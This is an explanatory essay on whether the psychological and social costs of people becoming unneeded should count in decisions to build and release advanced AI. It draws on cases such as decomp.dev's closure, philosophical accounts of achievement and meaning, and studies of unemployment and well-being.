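# Weighing human obsolescence costs in decisions to build and release advanced AI

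## The question and the terms it uses

An obsolescence cost is a psychological or social loss, separate from any lost income, that people suffer because nobody needs their effort any longer. Advanced AI could cause such losses for a great many people. The question is whether those who decide which systems to build and how to release them should count these losses, and if so, how.

Suppose a laboratory has trained a system that examines tissue samples for disease better than any pathologist. It misses fewer cancers and costs little to run. The government has agreed to pay every pathologist a full salary until retirement, but they would still lose their part in the work. Surgeons would stop phoning them, students would stop coming to learn from them, and a skill that took fifteen years to acquire would no longer be useful. Should the laboratory count that loss when deciding whether to release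 the system, or is it just an ordinary consequence of finding a better way to detect cancer?

The benefit to patients is a strong reason to release the system, and sympathy for the pathologists does not weaken it. The pathologists' loss can still count as a reason against release without being decisive. The laboratory might consider that loss, judge it small compared with the lives saved, and release the system without delay.

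### Where obsolescence cost begins and ends

The guaranteed salary removes income loss from the example. Income loss is the fall in earnings when a machine replaces a worker, and money could in principle make up for it. Whatever the pathologists would still lose on full pay is obsolescence cost. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction when they discuss a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. They argue that it would give people financial security but might leave a "meaning vacuum". They would prefer to spend the gains from AI on guaranteed jobs in fields such as mental health support and environmental restoration.

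In real cases, the loss of pay is seldom easy to separate from the loss of a craft. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, recall the Luddites, the Nottingham textile workers who violently opposed automation in the early nineteenth century. Employers were replacing them with less skilled workers on lower wages, at a time of high unemployment and inflation. The immediate threat was to their pay, and it is hard to tell how much of their anger concerned the craft itself.

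Loss of human control, in which AI systems act in ways people cannot understand or stop, is a separate worry. It is the basis for recent proposals from inside the AI companies to pace development. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes one from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Laboratories would adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and would promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Once a laboratory reached the milestone, it would no longer have this reason to hold back, and the pathologists would be no better off.

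Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has given investors a similar reason for keeping people in its own research. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company does not expect that it can safely let Claude build successive generations of models without meaningful human oversight, and it is considering a policy change to keep humans in charge of development. The change might well preserve some researchers' roles, but the reason for it is safety, not the researchers' sense of purpose.

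The two concerns overlap in places. Klowden and Tao warn that people who hand all their thinking to machines could lose the abilities they would need to monitor those machines. The lost skill would be a loss to the person who had it, and the weakened supervision would be a danger to everyone, so a careful tally would count each one once. Physical danger is easier to separate from obsolescence, because a weapon designed with a model's help would hurt people whether or not anyone needed their work.

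The term also excludes losses to the people who use the work. A patient who would rather hear a diagnosis from a human loses something when a machine delivers it, but that loss does not involve the patient's own effort.

Doing a task better than people is also not enough for a machine to make them obsolete. Klowden and Tao point out that no grandmaster has been able to beat the best chess engines for decades, yet chess thrives, and players use the engines to train and to revisit old theory. Other people need a pathologist's report, but hardly anybody outside the game ever needed a chess move, so the engines displaced little that players had been supplying to others.

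It also matters how long the loss lasts. A 55-year-old pathologist may never find another role that suits her as well, but a 20-year-old student can become a surgeon instead. Within a generation or two, nobody would be left who had trained for work that no longer existed. Such a loss is transitional, and it falls on a largely identifiable group of people. It becomes permanent if later generations also have nothing comparable to the old role.

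People may adapt to a machine that never goes away, so its permanence does not by itself make the loss permanent. O'Neill and colleagues offer retirees as an encouraging example of people whose identity does not depend on a job and who turn to community, care, learning and civic roles. But retirees have had careers and live among people who still work, so their contentment is weak evidence about how a twenty-year-old who will never have a career would fare.

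The student can move into surgery only if surgeons are still needed. When a single trade becomes obsolete, the rest of the economy still needs people. Superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans in virtually every intellectual task, would remove most alternatives at once. Whether each person would then be worse off than a pathologist who alone became redundant depends on what hurts about being replaced. Sharing the loss with everyone may soften it if the hurt comes mainly from losing status, but makes it worse if the hurt comes from no longer being useful to others, because no other way of being useful remains.

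### Four choices the cost could affect

Obsolescence cost could be relevant to deciding whether to build a system, when to release it, for which uses, and in what form. The build decision is whether to create a system with a given capability. The release decision covers the other three questions as well as who gets access, and it applies to a system's results as well as the system itself.

Developers make the initial build decision when they choose what to train and how far to take it, but a legislature can overrule them by prohibiting a capability. Buyers have almost no say, since a hospital that declines a system does not prevent it from being built. Refusing to build a system is also a poor way to protect any one profession, because a general-purpose model acquires many abilities together. A laboratory that refused to build anything capable of pathology would probably also have to give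 up many abilities that threaten no profession. Klowden and Tao regard the matter as largely closed because AI is already in wide use, and strict regulation now would disproportionately shut down the better uses, such as accelerating research, without eliminating the wasteful or malicious ones. Their view is reasonable for existing systems but has less force for systems that nobody has yet trained.

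There is more room for choice in the timing. The laboratory could hold its pathology system back for five years while trainees finish or change course, but in the meantime pathologists would miss cancers that the system would have caught. The developer sets the release date, a legislature can delay it by requiring a licence, and each hospital then decides when to buy.

Legislatures' largest role is in deciding how AI is used, although developers can also restrict what customers do with a system and buyers choose where to use it. O'Neill and colleagues want society to decide openly what it will let AI do. They propose a rule that gives AI the work people dislike, such as data entry, hazardous labour and routine logistics, and keeps it out of work that brings joy and meaning, such as teaching, caregiving, the arts and research. To show why a rule might be necessary, they compared 417 occupations.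 Using 2013 estimates of how easily machines could take over each job, they found that the most exposed jobs were the less satisfying and less meaningful ones. With 2023 estimates, which account for large language models, the pattern weakened or even reversed. The finding concerns exposure, and exposed jobs do not always disappear. The rule also sorts tasks by how the worker feels about them and leaves out what the pupil or the patient receives. For example, many pathologists presumably enjoy their work, so the rule could keep AI out of pathology even if it would help patients.

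The last choice, about form, is the least drastic. The laboratory could sell its system as a replacement for the pathologist's report or as a second reader that checks the report once it is written. Klowden and Tao recommend something close to the second arrangement for the medium term because AI makes unpredictable errors. They borrow terms from cybersecurity to separate "blue team" work, which creates new content, from "red team" work, which tests and verifies it, and they consider AI relatively safe in the red team. They accept that this reasoning would become obsolete if AI came to match experts in every practical respect. Anyone who still wanted the human to write the report would then need a different reason, and obsolescence cost could be one. Developers settle much of this through design, but a hospital can often impose its own arrangement on a system it has bought.

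### Why the question is live in 2026

The pathologists' predicament is invented. Parts of it are already visible in two real occupations, AI research and mathematics.

Europa Press reports that, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, Claude accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Average daily code contributions per engineer in the third quarter were over 45 times the 2024 level. By the company's own estimate, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, explains that Claude "leads" work when it can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise.

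The 26% figure deserves some caution because Anthropic's model was in effect assessing its own contribution. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and placed them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. The grader rated none of the work as fully autonomous. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the share alongside measures of oversight and computing resources to help the public follow the pace of development, but it does not cover how the engineers are faring.

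A separate company study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and employees were moving into monitoring them. These employees are still needed, despite the 90% figure for code. But their work has changed, and hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise. Junior posts have also become a smaller share of technical hiring. If that continues, the first people displaced may be would-be junior staff who are never hired.

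An outside assessment suggests that AI is also speeding up the development of better AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

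In mathematics, the change has reached the work that mathematicians value most. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counted about three famous open problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI. For 2026 she counted thirteen, all with AI, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. To measure AI use in everyday research, De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked all 152 new papers posted in two fields during one week of September. Forty per cent disclosed some use of AI, and 35% disclosed using it for the mathematics itself. More than half made no statement, so the true share was probably higher. The publisher Springer has told an editorial board De Bie serves on that it will require such statements for all new submissions by the end of the year.

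Forecasts for other professions give later dates. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which computer scientists gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks, including physical ones, by 2047. They also report that in 2020 users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in 2062, and that by April 2026 they expected it in 2032. The two forecasts concern different milestones, and both came before most of the year's results in mathematics. Someone entering a profession at 25 in 2026 would be 31 at the earlier date and 46 at the later one. If the change came at either date, much of today's workforce would live through it.

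In March 2026, Klowden, who works in the study of art, and Tao, a mathematician, explicitly called for weighing the human costs of AI against its benefits. They write that these costs must be "quantified at a local level and a global level". They also want an assessment of each use that names its intended beneficiaries, and they consider it intolerable for a few people to make extreme gains at the expense of millions. Their "human costs" are broader than obsolescence cost because they include lost livelihoods, and much of their argument concerns who gets the money. The case of the pathologists on full pay would be a harder test of their argument, because the beneficiaries are patients and nobody is poorer.

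Not every mathematician would weigh a loss of role in these decisions. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), admits that he fears for his own job, but he objects that recent statements by mathematicians confuse such fears with the aim of research. He would protect the human ability to understand mathematics, but he would not keep problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working. This distinction is part of the dispute over how AI companies release their proofs.

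Klowden and Tao concede that the measures for such a weighing are "still fuzzy and ill-defined". They ask whether to keep counting monetary gains and losses, add access to resources, or include quality of life and happiness. They do not know how to compare happiness with the other measures if it is included.

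## What people lose when their effort is no longer needed

If a better machine replaced the pathologists, they would lose several things of value even on full pay. They could recover those that depend only on the work being hard by continuing it as a hobby, but a hobby would not restore those that depend on somebody needing the result.

In October 2026, a group of hobbyists experienced this kind of loss. They had never been paid, so they lost no income.

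### The volunteers of decomp.dev

Decompiling a video game means working backwards from the finished program to readable source code. People do it to run old games on new machines, modify them, find glitches that help players finish faster, or for the challenge. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes the founder of the tracking site decomp.dev as recalling that even a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years. The site gave each game a percentage meter, which rose as volunteers recreated the original's functions one by one. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* calls the meter a "simple celebration of human effort".

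On 15 October Luke Street, the founder of decomp.dev, announced that the site was closing. Recent AI models had made decompilation far easier, and the meter that had once kept volunteers going had turned the work into "a hollow numbers game". *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026) describes a partial closure, in which Street switched off the public index and stopped taking new projects but existing projects kept their pages.

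VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports that Street thinks AI can speed up decompilation a good deal when people use it properly, and does not regard it as the main problem. The complaint was about "hostile forks", in which outsiders copied a half-finished project, completed it with AI and gave nothing back. Others rushed out barely working versions of a game while volunteers were still decompiling it. More considerate behaviour would have prevented much of this, but a one per cent rise on the progress meter would still not have shown that anybody had worked for it.

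### Achievement

The philosopher Gwen Bradford gives a detailed account of why hard work might be valuable in itself. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes an achievement as "a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product". Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, explains how her book *Achievement* uses these terms. An activity is difficult if it takes enough intense effort from the person doing it, so tying a shoelace can be difficult for someone who has just lost a hand. The threshold for enough effort is lower for board games than for marathons. Competence requires enough justified true beliefs about how one's actions bring about the result, so a windfall is not an achievement.

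In *The Value of Achievements*, Bradford (2012) argues that the value of what an achievement produces, such as a cure for cancer, is not enough to explain the value of the achievement. Her explanation starts from the idea that it is good for people to exercise central human capacities. On her account, difficult activity exercises the will, competent activity exercises reason, and using both in a single process is worth more than using each separately.

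On this account, how much someone achieves does not depend on whether anyone needs the product or whether a machine could make it faster. *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (Lederman, 2025) describes William Shanks, a Victorian mathematician who spent years calculating a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers by hand. Sixty years after his death, a machine could do the same work in a day. If Bradford is right, the machine did not diminish what Shanks had achieved, and a volunteer who decompiles a game by hand today achieves as much as one who did so in 2020.

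Bradford's reliance on effort has drawn criticism. Von Kriegstein points out that it makes an Olympic gold medal no greater an achievement for the swimmer Michael Phelps than swimming a mile within an hour is for a child who finds it equally hard. The same problem arises for an experienced pathologist who easily makes many diagnoses that a trainee would struggle with. It would be odd if her skill had reduced her achievement. In *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019), Hirji concludes that Bradford focuses too narrowly on the will and proposes that achievements can express any of a range of human capacities. The pathologist's easy diagnoses could then count as achievements, but her achievement still would not depend on anyone needing her.

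Bradford accepts that the product can add to an achievement's overall value. Finding a cancer in a living patient would then be worth more than finding the same cancer in an archive of old slides. A pathologist who kept reading old slides as a hobby would lose that extra value but keep the rest.

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, judge an achievement by the value of the output, the person's own contribution to it, the effort or dedication it required, and whether the person acted voluntarily. They argue that automation tends to reduce the first three even for people who keep their jobs, leaving an "achievement gap". Workers who maintain the machines are like a touring musician's road crew, who are important to the show but don't perform in it. A warehouse worker who follows a route chosen by an algorithm has little room for judgment. People who direct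 the machines have a stronger claim to achievement, but even AlphaGo's designers did not work out the moves that won its games of Go.

In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) argues that the thesis is ambiguous between a weak version, that gaps may appear, and a strong version, that automation may leave people with fewer possibilities for achievement on balance. Danaher and Nyholm's examples support the weak version, but the strong one is harder to establish because an engineer who directs a hundred AI agents might complete a project that no human team would have attempted. Danaher and Nyholm could reply that such jobs mostly go to an elite few, so total achievement might rise while most workers achieve less.

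They also say that you cannot earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to preserve achievement by not using AI. Difficulty is part of the purpose of a game, but a pathologist who insisted on reading slides unaided when a program would do it better might be adding difficulty for no good reason.

### Status and self-respect

Danaher and Nyholm open with Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion of Go who lost 4–1 to AlphaGo in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, saying that he saw no point in going on. His case does not fit their theory very well. They regard his victories as neither good nor bad for the world, but praiseworthy because of the excellence he showed, and he could still show that excellence against human opponents after AlphaGo. But he could no longer be the best because, as he put it, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated".

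Status depends on comparison and on other people's recognition. It doesn't require effort to be necessary or hard, since people have long given high status to aristocrats who did very little. Chess players kept their status after computers overtook them because they still rank themselves against one another. Game decompilers found it harder to keep theirs because outsiders were releasing finished games built on their work. *It's Insulting & Hurtful* (Yarwood, 2026) reports the anger of one developer, who was decompiling the racing game Beetle Adventure Racing and thought an ethical hacker would recognise that "this is some guy's project".

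A job also gives people a more basic kind of standing. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (*AI & Society*, 2026), Scripter draws on the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who argues that the surrounding culture forces people who permanently lose paid work to see themselves as "freeloaders". He also cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who attribute the despair in American working-class communities more to the loss of meaning, dignity and community than of money. But those communities lost money too, and most other people in the country still had jobs. Scripter accepts that the shame may not arise where nobody has worked for a long time.

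Scripter notes that low-status work can itself be a "badge of failure", so losing it might even be a relief if the worker could count on an income and other people's respect. Justice may also require a society to protect self-respect, rather than treat it as one good among many.

### Being needed by others

Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote his essay because he had fits of dread about a future in which everyone loses their job. In it, he assumes that things otherwise go well and asks whether the end of work would still be an irreparable loss.

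Lederman begins with discovery, which he grew up regarding as one of the best things a person could do with their life. If machines always made discoveries first, human discovery would end, because nobody can be first to discover what a machine has already found. But he comes to think that being first does not matter in itself. If we learned that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, Fleming's life would be no worse, because he would still have saved all those people. On this view, a discovery matters because of what it brings about, including the discoverer's joy and the understanding it gives.

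Service is different because the work must be needed. Lederman defines service as work that meets other people's significant needs and wants, and he thinks it clearly makes the worker's own life go better. If machines already cure every disease, a doctor can practise medicine as an exercise, but she cannot save anyone who would otherwise have died. The young Karl Marx went further and held that people fully realise their nature only by producing what others need. Lederman describes "hardline pessimists" who believe that no other good could make up for losing service.

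He gives the pessimists two answers. The first is that they overlook how bad most work is. He cites Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in China who could not find a job that left him time for himself. Luo chose to read and do as he pleased, and his 2021 post defending that life, "Lying Flat is Justice", went viral. His second answer to the pessimists is that it would be narcissistic to regret the end of suffering and disease because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero.

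The second answer is a good reason not to wish disease back, but the doctor may still have lost something. Lederman agrees that humanity would lose something of value if its work were no longer needed. He denies only that the loss would outweigh everything gained.

He compares his feeling to grief for the dialects of Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his in-laws live. The dialects have words for every stage of preparing a chestnut, but young people no longer speak them. Older people mourn the dialects but do not want to return to a time when they could not be sure of a meal. So grief can be reasonable even when the change that caused it was for the better.

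The future Lederman imagines would still contain love, friendship, magnificent art and journeys to Mars. People could work on their own characters and take on "artificial projects" such as learning a piano piece or training for a marathon. He thinks such projects could become "the backbone of purpose in our lives", and that this world would have more than enough good in it to compensate for the loss of work. But he finds little personal consolation in this. His parents taught him to be proud of contributing to society, and he would not know how to be proud of a life spent on games, however good it was.

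### Whether games can take the place of work

Lederman uses the term "artificial projects" for what the philosopher Bernard Suits called games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits defined playing a game as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but she accepts the rule against doing so because without it there would be no golf. Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines supply everything people could want. Work would have no purpose there and only games would be worth doing, so he concluded that playing games is the ideal human activity.

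In *Games and the Good*, Hurka and Tasioulas examine why an activity with a trivial goal should be worth anything. Hurka answers that a game has value because its rules make success difficult, and further value because players choose it for that difficulty. The Prindle Institute (2026) similarly uses Bradford's theory to defend the hours people spend trying to beat a boss in the video game Dark Souls. *Games and the Good Life* argues that even someone who plays badly by any objective standard can enjoy the goods of achievement.

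In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which the economy no longer needs human labour, from deep redundancy, in which practical effort outside work loses its point too. A retired pathologist in a shallowly redundant world can still cook for her family and teach her grandchildren to read, but in a deeply redundant world a machine would do both better. Lederman takes up Bostrom's example of bringing up children. If a robot would never lose patience with a child and you sometimes would, insisting on doing it yourself might be selfish. Lederman is not sure, because everyday care meets small needs, and the value people get from helping each other might outweigh the robot's greater skill. A child may also want her father in particular, and a better carer would not satisfy that want.

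Games still require human effort even under deep redundancy, because a machine cannot run your marathon for you. They provide achievement, skill and often company, but not service, because players choose the obstacles and nobody outside the game needs the result. A teammate may need you to turn up on Saturday, but only because you have both agreed to play.

Suits saw that this might not satisfy people. Near the end of *The Grasshopper*, his hero imagines people in utopia deciding that a life of nothing but games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than those built by computers, and eventually outlaw the computers.

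Jason Polak, a reader of Lederman's essay, raised a similar objection, that most people, unlike academics, could not find real meaning without objectives that go beyond games. Lederman replied that academics are, if anything, worse at this than others because they love their jobs and get so much satisfaction from them. Neither offered evidence about people in general, but Lederman's reply fits his own case, since he is an academic and games do not console him.

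Once AI could do the work, decompiling by hand became close to a game in Suits's sense. The decompilers were still free to play it, but a game only works if the players keep to the same rules. Chess organisers can ban engines from a tournament and watch the players, but Street told readers that it had become impossible to tell which decompiling projects humans were leading, and one hobbyist could not police hundreds of them. To keep its activity as a game, a group like this would need some way to show who had done the work.

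### Skill, understanding and shared practice

Developing a skill takes difficult practice, which people can do even if nobody needs the results. Danaher and Nyholm note that mastery requires "at most" an output that is neither good nor bad, and they say the same of belonging to a community of fellow workers. They therefore consider compensating workers for lost achievement with more training, autonomy and camaraderie. But they suspect that good morale would seem hollow in an office where the only work left was stapling sheets of paper together.

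A skill may also be hard to keep up when nobody needs it. Few people would spend fifteen years learning pathology for pleasure. People would also lose the institutions that made the skill attainable, so a hobbyist would have no supply of fresh cases and no senior colleague to correct her.

Understanding is less at risk. Lederman thinks that some truths, such as those of mathematics or about the nature of our existence, are good to understand even if someone else found them first. This kind of understanding doesn't depend on people's effort being needed, and it need not even be hard to gain if a machine can explain things well. People would still learn but no longer discover, which is little comfort to Lederman, who was trained to produce knowledge. Street likewise regards decompilation as mainly a form of research. The notice on the site reads, "We love these games and want to understand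 how they work." Someone who gets a working copy of a game from an AI system may have no idea how its code works but could still study it, though with one less reason to do so.

Membership of a community depends on people needing one another, whether or not anyone else needs what they make. Koebler describes decompilation as work that once required intense collaboration between volunteers with different skills. Similarly, a choir still needs its tenors despite the existence of recordings, because the members want to sing the piece themselves. A contributor who can finish decompiling a game alone with an AI subscription no longer has to ask anyone for help, and that can break up a community even if its members remain as skilled as before.

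Lederman fears he would no longer feel part of humanity's joint effort to advance knowledge. He feels part of it now, although he works in what he calls a "little backwater", because he understands enough of what the leading figures are doing. He might not understand a superintelligence's work well enough to feel part of it. Playing games would not help much with this loss, since no game is humanity's common project.

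### When the loss is of a particular life

In his 2026 paper, Scripter argues that a person who loses one source of achievement or company cannot always make up for it with another of equal worth. He is answering writers such as John Danaher, who holds that there are better sources of meaning than paid work, which is hierarchical and limits autonomy. The economist Daniel Susskind adds that people find meaning in jobs largely because jobs take up most of their time, and that they could find it elsewhere if they lived differently. Scripter accepts this, but replies that if meaning depends on how people have lived, those who have lived around their work cannot simply draw it from something else.

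Scripter distinguishes "thin" from "thick" theories of meaning. On a thin subjectivist theory, an activity is meaningful because of the attitudes a person has now, so anything that produced the same attitudes would be equally meaningful. On a thick theory, meaning comes from relations a person has built up over time. Scripter draws on Bernard Williams's idea of a "ground project", an undertaking so central to someone's life that it gives them a reason to go on living. He also uses Michael Cholbi's work on practical identity, the description under which people value themselves and find their lives worth living.

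If self-driving vehicles replaced a long-haul trucker, she might have other activities available, such as music, sport and voluntary work, that are as valuable as driving by any impartial standard. But if she thinks of herself as a trucker and has built her life around driving, she may have neither the training nor the desire to take them up. Scripter calls this the "accessibility problem", because the alternatives exist but she cannot yet draw meaning from them.

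AI could make the problem worse by suddenly removing a source of meaning from a person's life, which Scripter calls a "meaning whack", or by removing a whole kind of source, such as a skill or a role, which Scripter calls a "meaning wipe". A whack leaves people little time to adapt, and a wipe means that the trucker cannot just find another haulage firm. Both can happen even if automation creates as many jobs as it destroys, because the new jobs may be in a distant city and suit a different sort of person.

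One objection is that people rebuild their lives after losses at least as great, such as bereavement, disabling injury and exile. Scripter concedes that people can form new identities and projects, sometimes suddenly. He claims only that the change may be slow and difficult and that some people never complete it, which is much weaker than the statement in his abstract that the loss "cannot be compensated for or offset elsewhere".

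Bereavement supports only part of the stronger claim. A widower who remarries has not replaced his first wife, but his life may be as good as it was before. Similarly, Scripter's theory gives a convincing reason to think that the trucker's old life is irreplaceable, but not that she must be permanently worse off. The harm consists of the years before people recover, and the lives of those who never do. How many people never recover, and how unhappy they are, are empirical questions.

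The comparison with bereavement may also be too hopeful. Most widowers recover in an otherwise intact world, with friends whose lives are going on as usual. After a meaning wipe, the trucker's friends from the road would have lost their roles at the same time. If she retrained, AI might soon take her new role as well, and people have much less experience of recovering from the same loss repeatedly.

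On the other hand, a thick theory implies that people lose very little if they never built their lives around work. These people include workers who hated their jobs, such as Luo, and generations born after the change. Scripter limits his argument to the transition for this reason, and Lederman likewise expects his children's generation to know how to live in the new world. Being needed is the exception, because if Lederman is right that service makes a person's own life go better, someone born too late to be of service would miss that good without ever having built a life around it.

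| What is lost | Theory or case | What it depends on | Whether something else can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Bradford; Danaher and Nyholm | Difficulty and competence; for Danaher and Nyholm, the value of the output also counts | Mostly, through games and other chosen projects, but without the added worth of a useful result |
| Being needed by others | Lederman on service; Bostrom on deep redundancy | Necessity | Not by games; partly by relationships in which someone wants a particular person's care |
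| Status and self-respect | Scripter on societies centred on work; the case of Lee Sedol | Other people's recognition | Yes, if people compare themselves with one another and leave machines out; harder while most others still have jobs |
| Skill | Danaher and Nyholm on mastery | Difficulty, and institutions that teach it | Often, though long professional training may not survive as a hobby |
| Understanding | Lederman | Neither necessity nor difficulty | Learning remains, but being the first to discover something does not |
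| Community of practice | The decomp.dev case | Members' need for one another | Yes, if members can agree on rules and check that others keep them |
| A project central to one's life | Scripter's thick theory of meaning | Personal history | Not like for like; many people build a new one in time, and some never do |

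## Evidence on how large the loss is

No society has yet stopped needing its members' effort, so nobody can measure the loss directly. Researchers have instead studied people without jobs and people whose jobs are changing as AI takes over some of their tasks. Many of these studies measure life satisfaction by asking people how satisfied they are with their life as a whole, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Others report changes in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people in the sample typically differ from one another.

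### Paid work compared with equal cash

The best evidence on what work provides besides pay comes from refugee camps in Bangladesh. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees, whom the law bars from formal employment. Only 11% had worked in the previous month, and 78% met the screening threshold for depression. The researchers randomly assigned 149 camp blocks to three groups. In the first, 415 people had a part-time job for eight weeks that paid about 450 taka ($5.30) a week. In the second, 165 people received the same amount for answering a five-minute weekly survey. The control group, also 165 people, answered the survey for 50 taka.

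The job involved walking around the block four times a day and recording what fifteen neighbours were doing. It took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. The researchers told the workers that aid organisations would use the data to provide better services.

Compared with the control group, the workers improved by 0.21 units on an index that combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and three other measures. Cash alone raised the index by 0.06, too little to distinguish from zero. The workers' depression scores improved by 0.24 standard deviations, almost as much as the 0.26 gap between refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar and those who had not. The workers also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, so they were probably not just telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear.

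Life satisfaction, by contrast, rose almost as much with cash (0.23 SD) as with work (0.29 SD), and the difference could easily be due to chance. In German surveys, one SD is a little under two points on the 0 to 10 scale. If the same were true in the camps, having a job would have added only about 0.1 points to what the money did. Looking only at life satisfaction would therefore miss most of the benefit of work that this trial found.

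After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week at various wages, including zero. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. About 55% would do so even if it meant giving up a payment of 200 taka for answering a short survey, which was roughly what the average participant had in savings. The paper's abstract gives this second figure as 66%. Some workers may have hoped that the work would lead to another job. To test this, the researchers had given half of the participants a certificate to show future employers, but the certificate did not improve the workers' well-being.

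The reason the work helped is less clear. Workers felt worse the longer it had been since their last working day, which suggests that doing the job mattered and not just having one. A calendar showing their working days in advance made no difference, and people who had been idle for more of the day did not benefit more than others. The clearest change was in how valuable people felt to their families. Men ranked their own value higher when they worked and, if anything, lower when they received only cash. Women's rankings rose by a similar, small amount whether they worked or received only cash.

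Hardly anyone in the camps had a job, which makes them closer in that respect to a world of universal obsolescence than almost anywhere else. Work still helped the refugees, so joblessness can evidently do harm even where it is normal. But the refugees were also poor, confined and recently bereaved, and most had worked before they fled. No group in the trial did work that they knew to be useless, so the results cannot show whether people benefited from being needed or from earning money through their own effort. A government that wanted to create jobs for people replaced by machines would need to know which of these mattered.

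### What unemployment does to life satisfaction

Social scientists have known since the 1930s that unemployed people lose more than their wages. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village that depended on a textile mill, after the mill closed in the Depression. They found that the villagers did less despite having more free time. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half, even though borrowing had become free. Hussam and colleagues quote a woman who longed to return to the factory and said, "It's not only for the money".

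Jahoda later argued that a job has five latent benefits, which people get without having taken the job for their sake: time structure, social contact, shared purpose, status and regular activity. In a later meta-analysis of 90 sources covering 69,723 people, each of the five was correlated with lower distress and higher life satisfaction. So was having enough money, which had an especially strong link with life satisfaction. Some of these correlations may arise because contented people find it easier to keep jobs and friends.

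Marienthal is the nearest historical case to a whole community becoming unnecessary at once. The villagers found little comfort in sharing their misfortune, but they were living on meagre relief payments that eventually ran out, so nobody can say how they would have fared on full pay.

Later researchers have used panel surveys, which question the same people year after year. *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and Connolly, 2022) combined 46 samples from 29 such studies in developed economies. Unemployment lowered both life satisfaction and mental health. The harm was greater for men than for women, and it grew the longer unemployment lasted. What Works Wellbeing (2017), a British research centre, puts the gap between unemployed and employed people at about 0.5 points out of 10.

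Part of that gap is due to lost income, and part may exist because people who were already unhappy are more likely to lose their jobs. To account for both, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, compare each person with themselves in other years and adjust for household income. Their data cover 1,198 men and 765 women in Germany, all of whom eventually retired. Men's life satisfaction was 0.29 points lower during a spell of unemployment that led straight into retirement and 0.64 points lower during other spells. For women the figures were 0.25 and 0.16, though the 0.16 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

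These figures could overstate the cost of obsolescence, because unemployed people also worry about future income, and adjusting for current income does not remove the effect of that worry from the estimates. The figures could also be too low, because the economists adjusted for how satisfied people were with their health. If unemployment made someone ill, the estimates would leave out part of that harm.

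Clark's *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) gives another reason to think these estimates are too low. Clark found that people whose well-being fell most when they lost their jobs were less likely to remain unemployed. Those who stay out of work for years may therefore be the people who mind it least. If machines did all the work, the people who mind it most could no longer escape unemployment by finding another job.

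People usually recover at least partly from bereavement or disability, but life satisfaction generally stays low for as long as unemployment lasts. However, Hetschko and colleagues describe earlier research in which long-term unemployed people felt about as good over the course of a day as employed people did. They were sadder than employed people when doing similar things, but they spent the working hours on activities they enjoyed more than work. If only hour-to-hour feelings count, the average loss from unemployment might be close to zero.

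### When nobody expects you to work

Studying unemployed people who retire is one way to find out why unemployment hurts. When a long-term unemployed person in Germany retires, their days stay much the same and their income barely changes. The main difference is that other people no longer expect them to have a job. Retirement should therefore make them more satisfied if unemployment hurts because it breaks a social norm, but not if it hurts because they lack the time structure, company or activity that Jahoda described.

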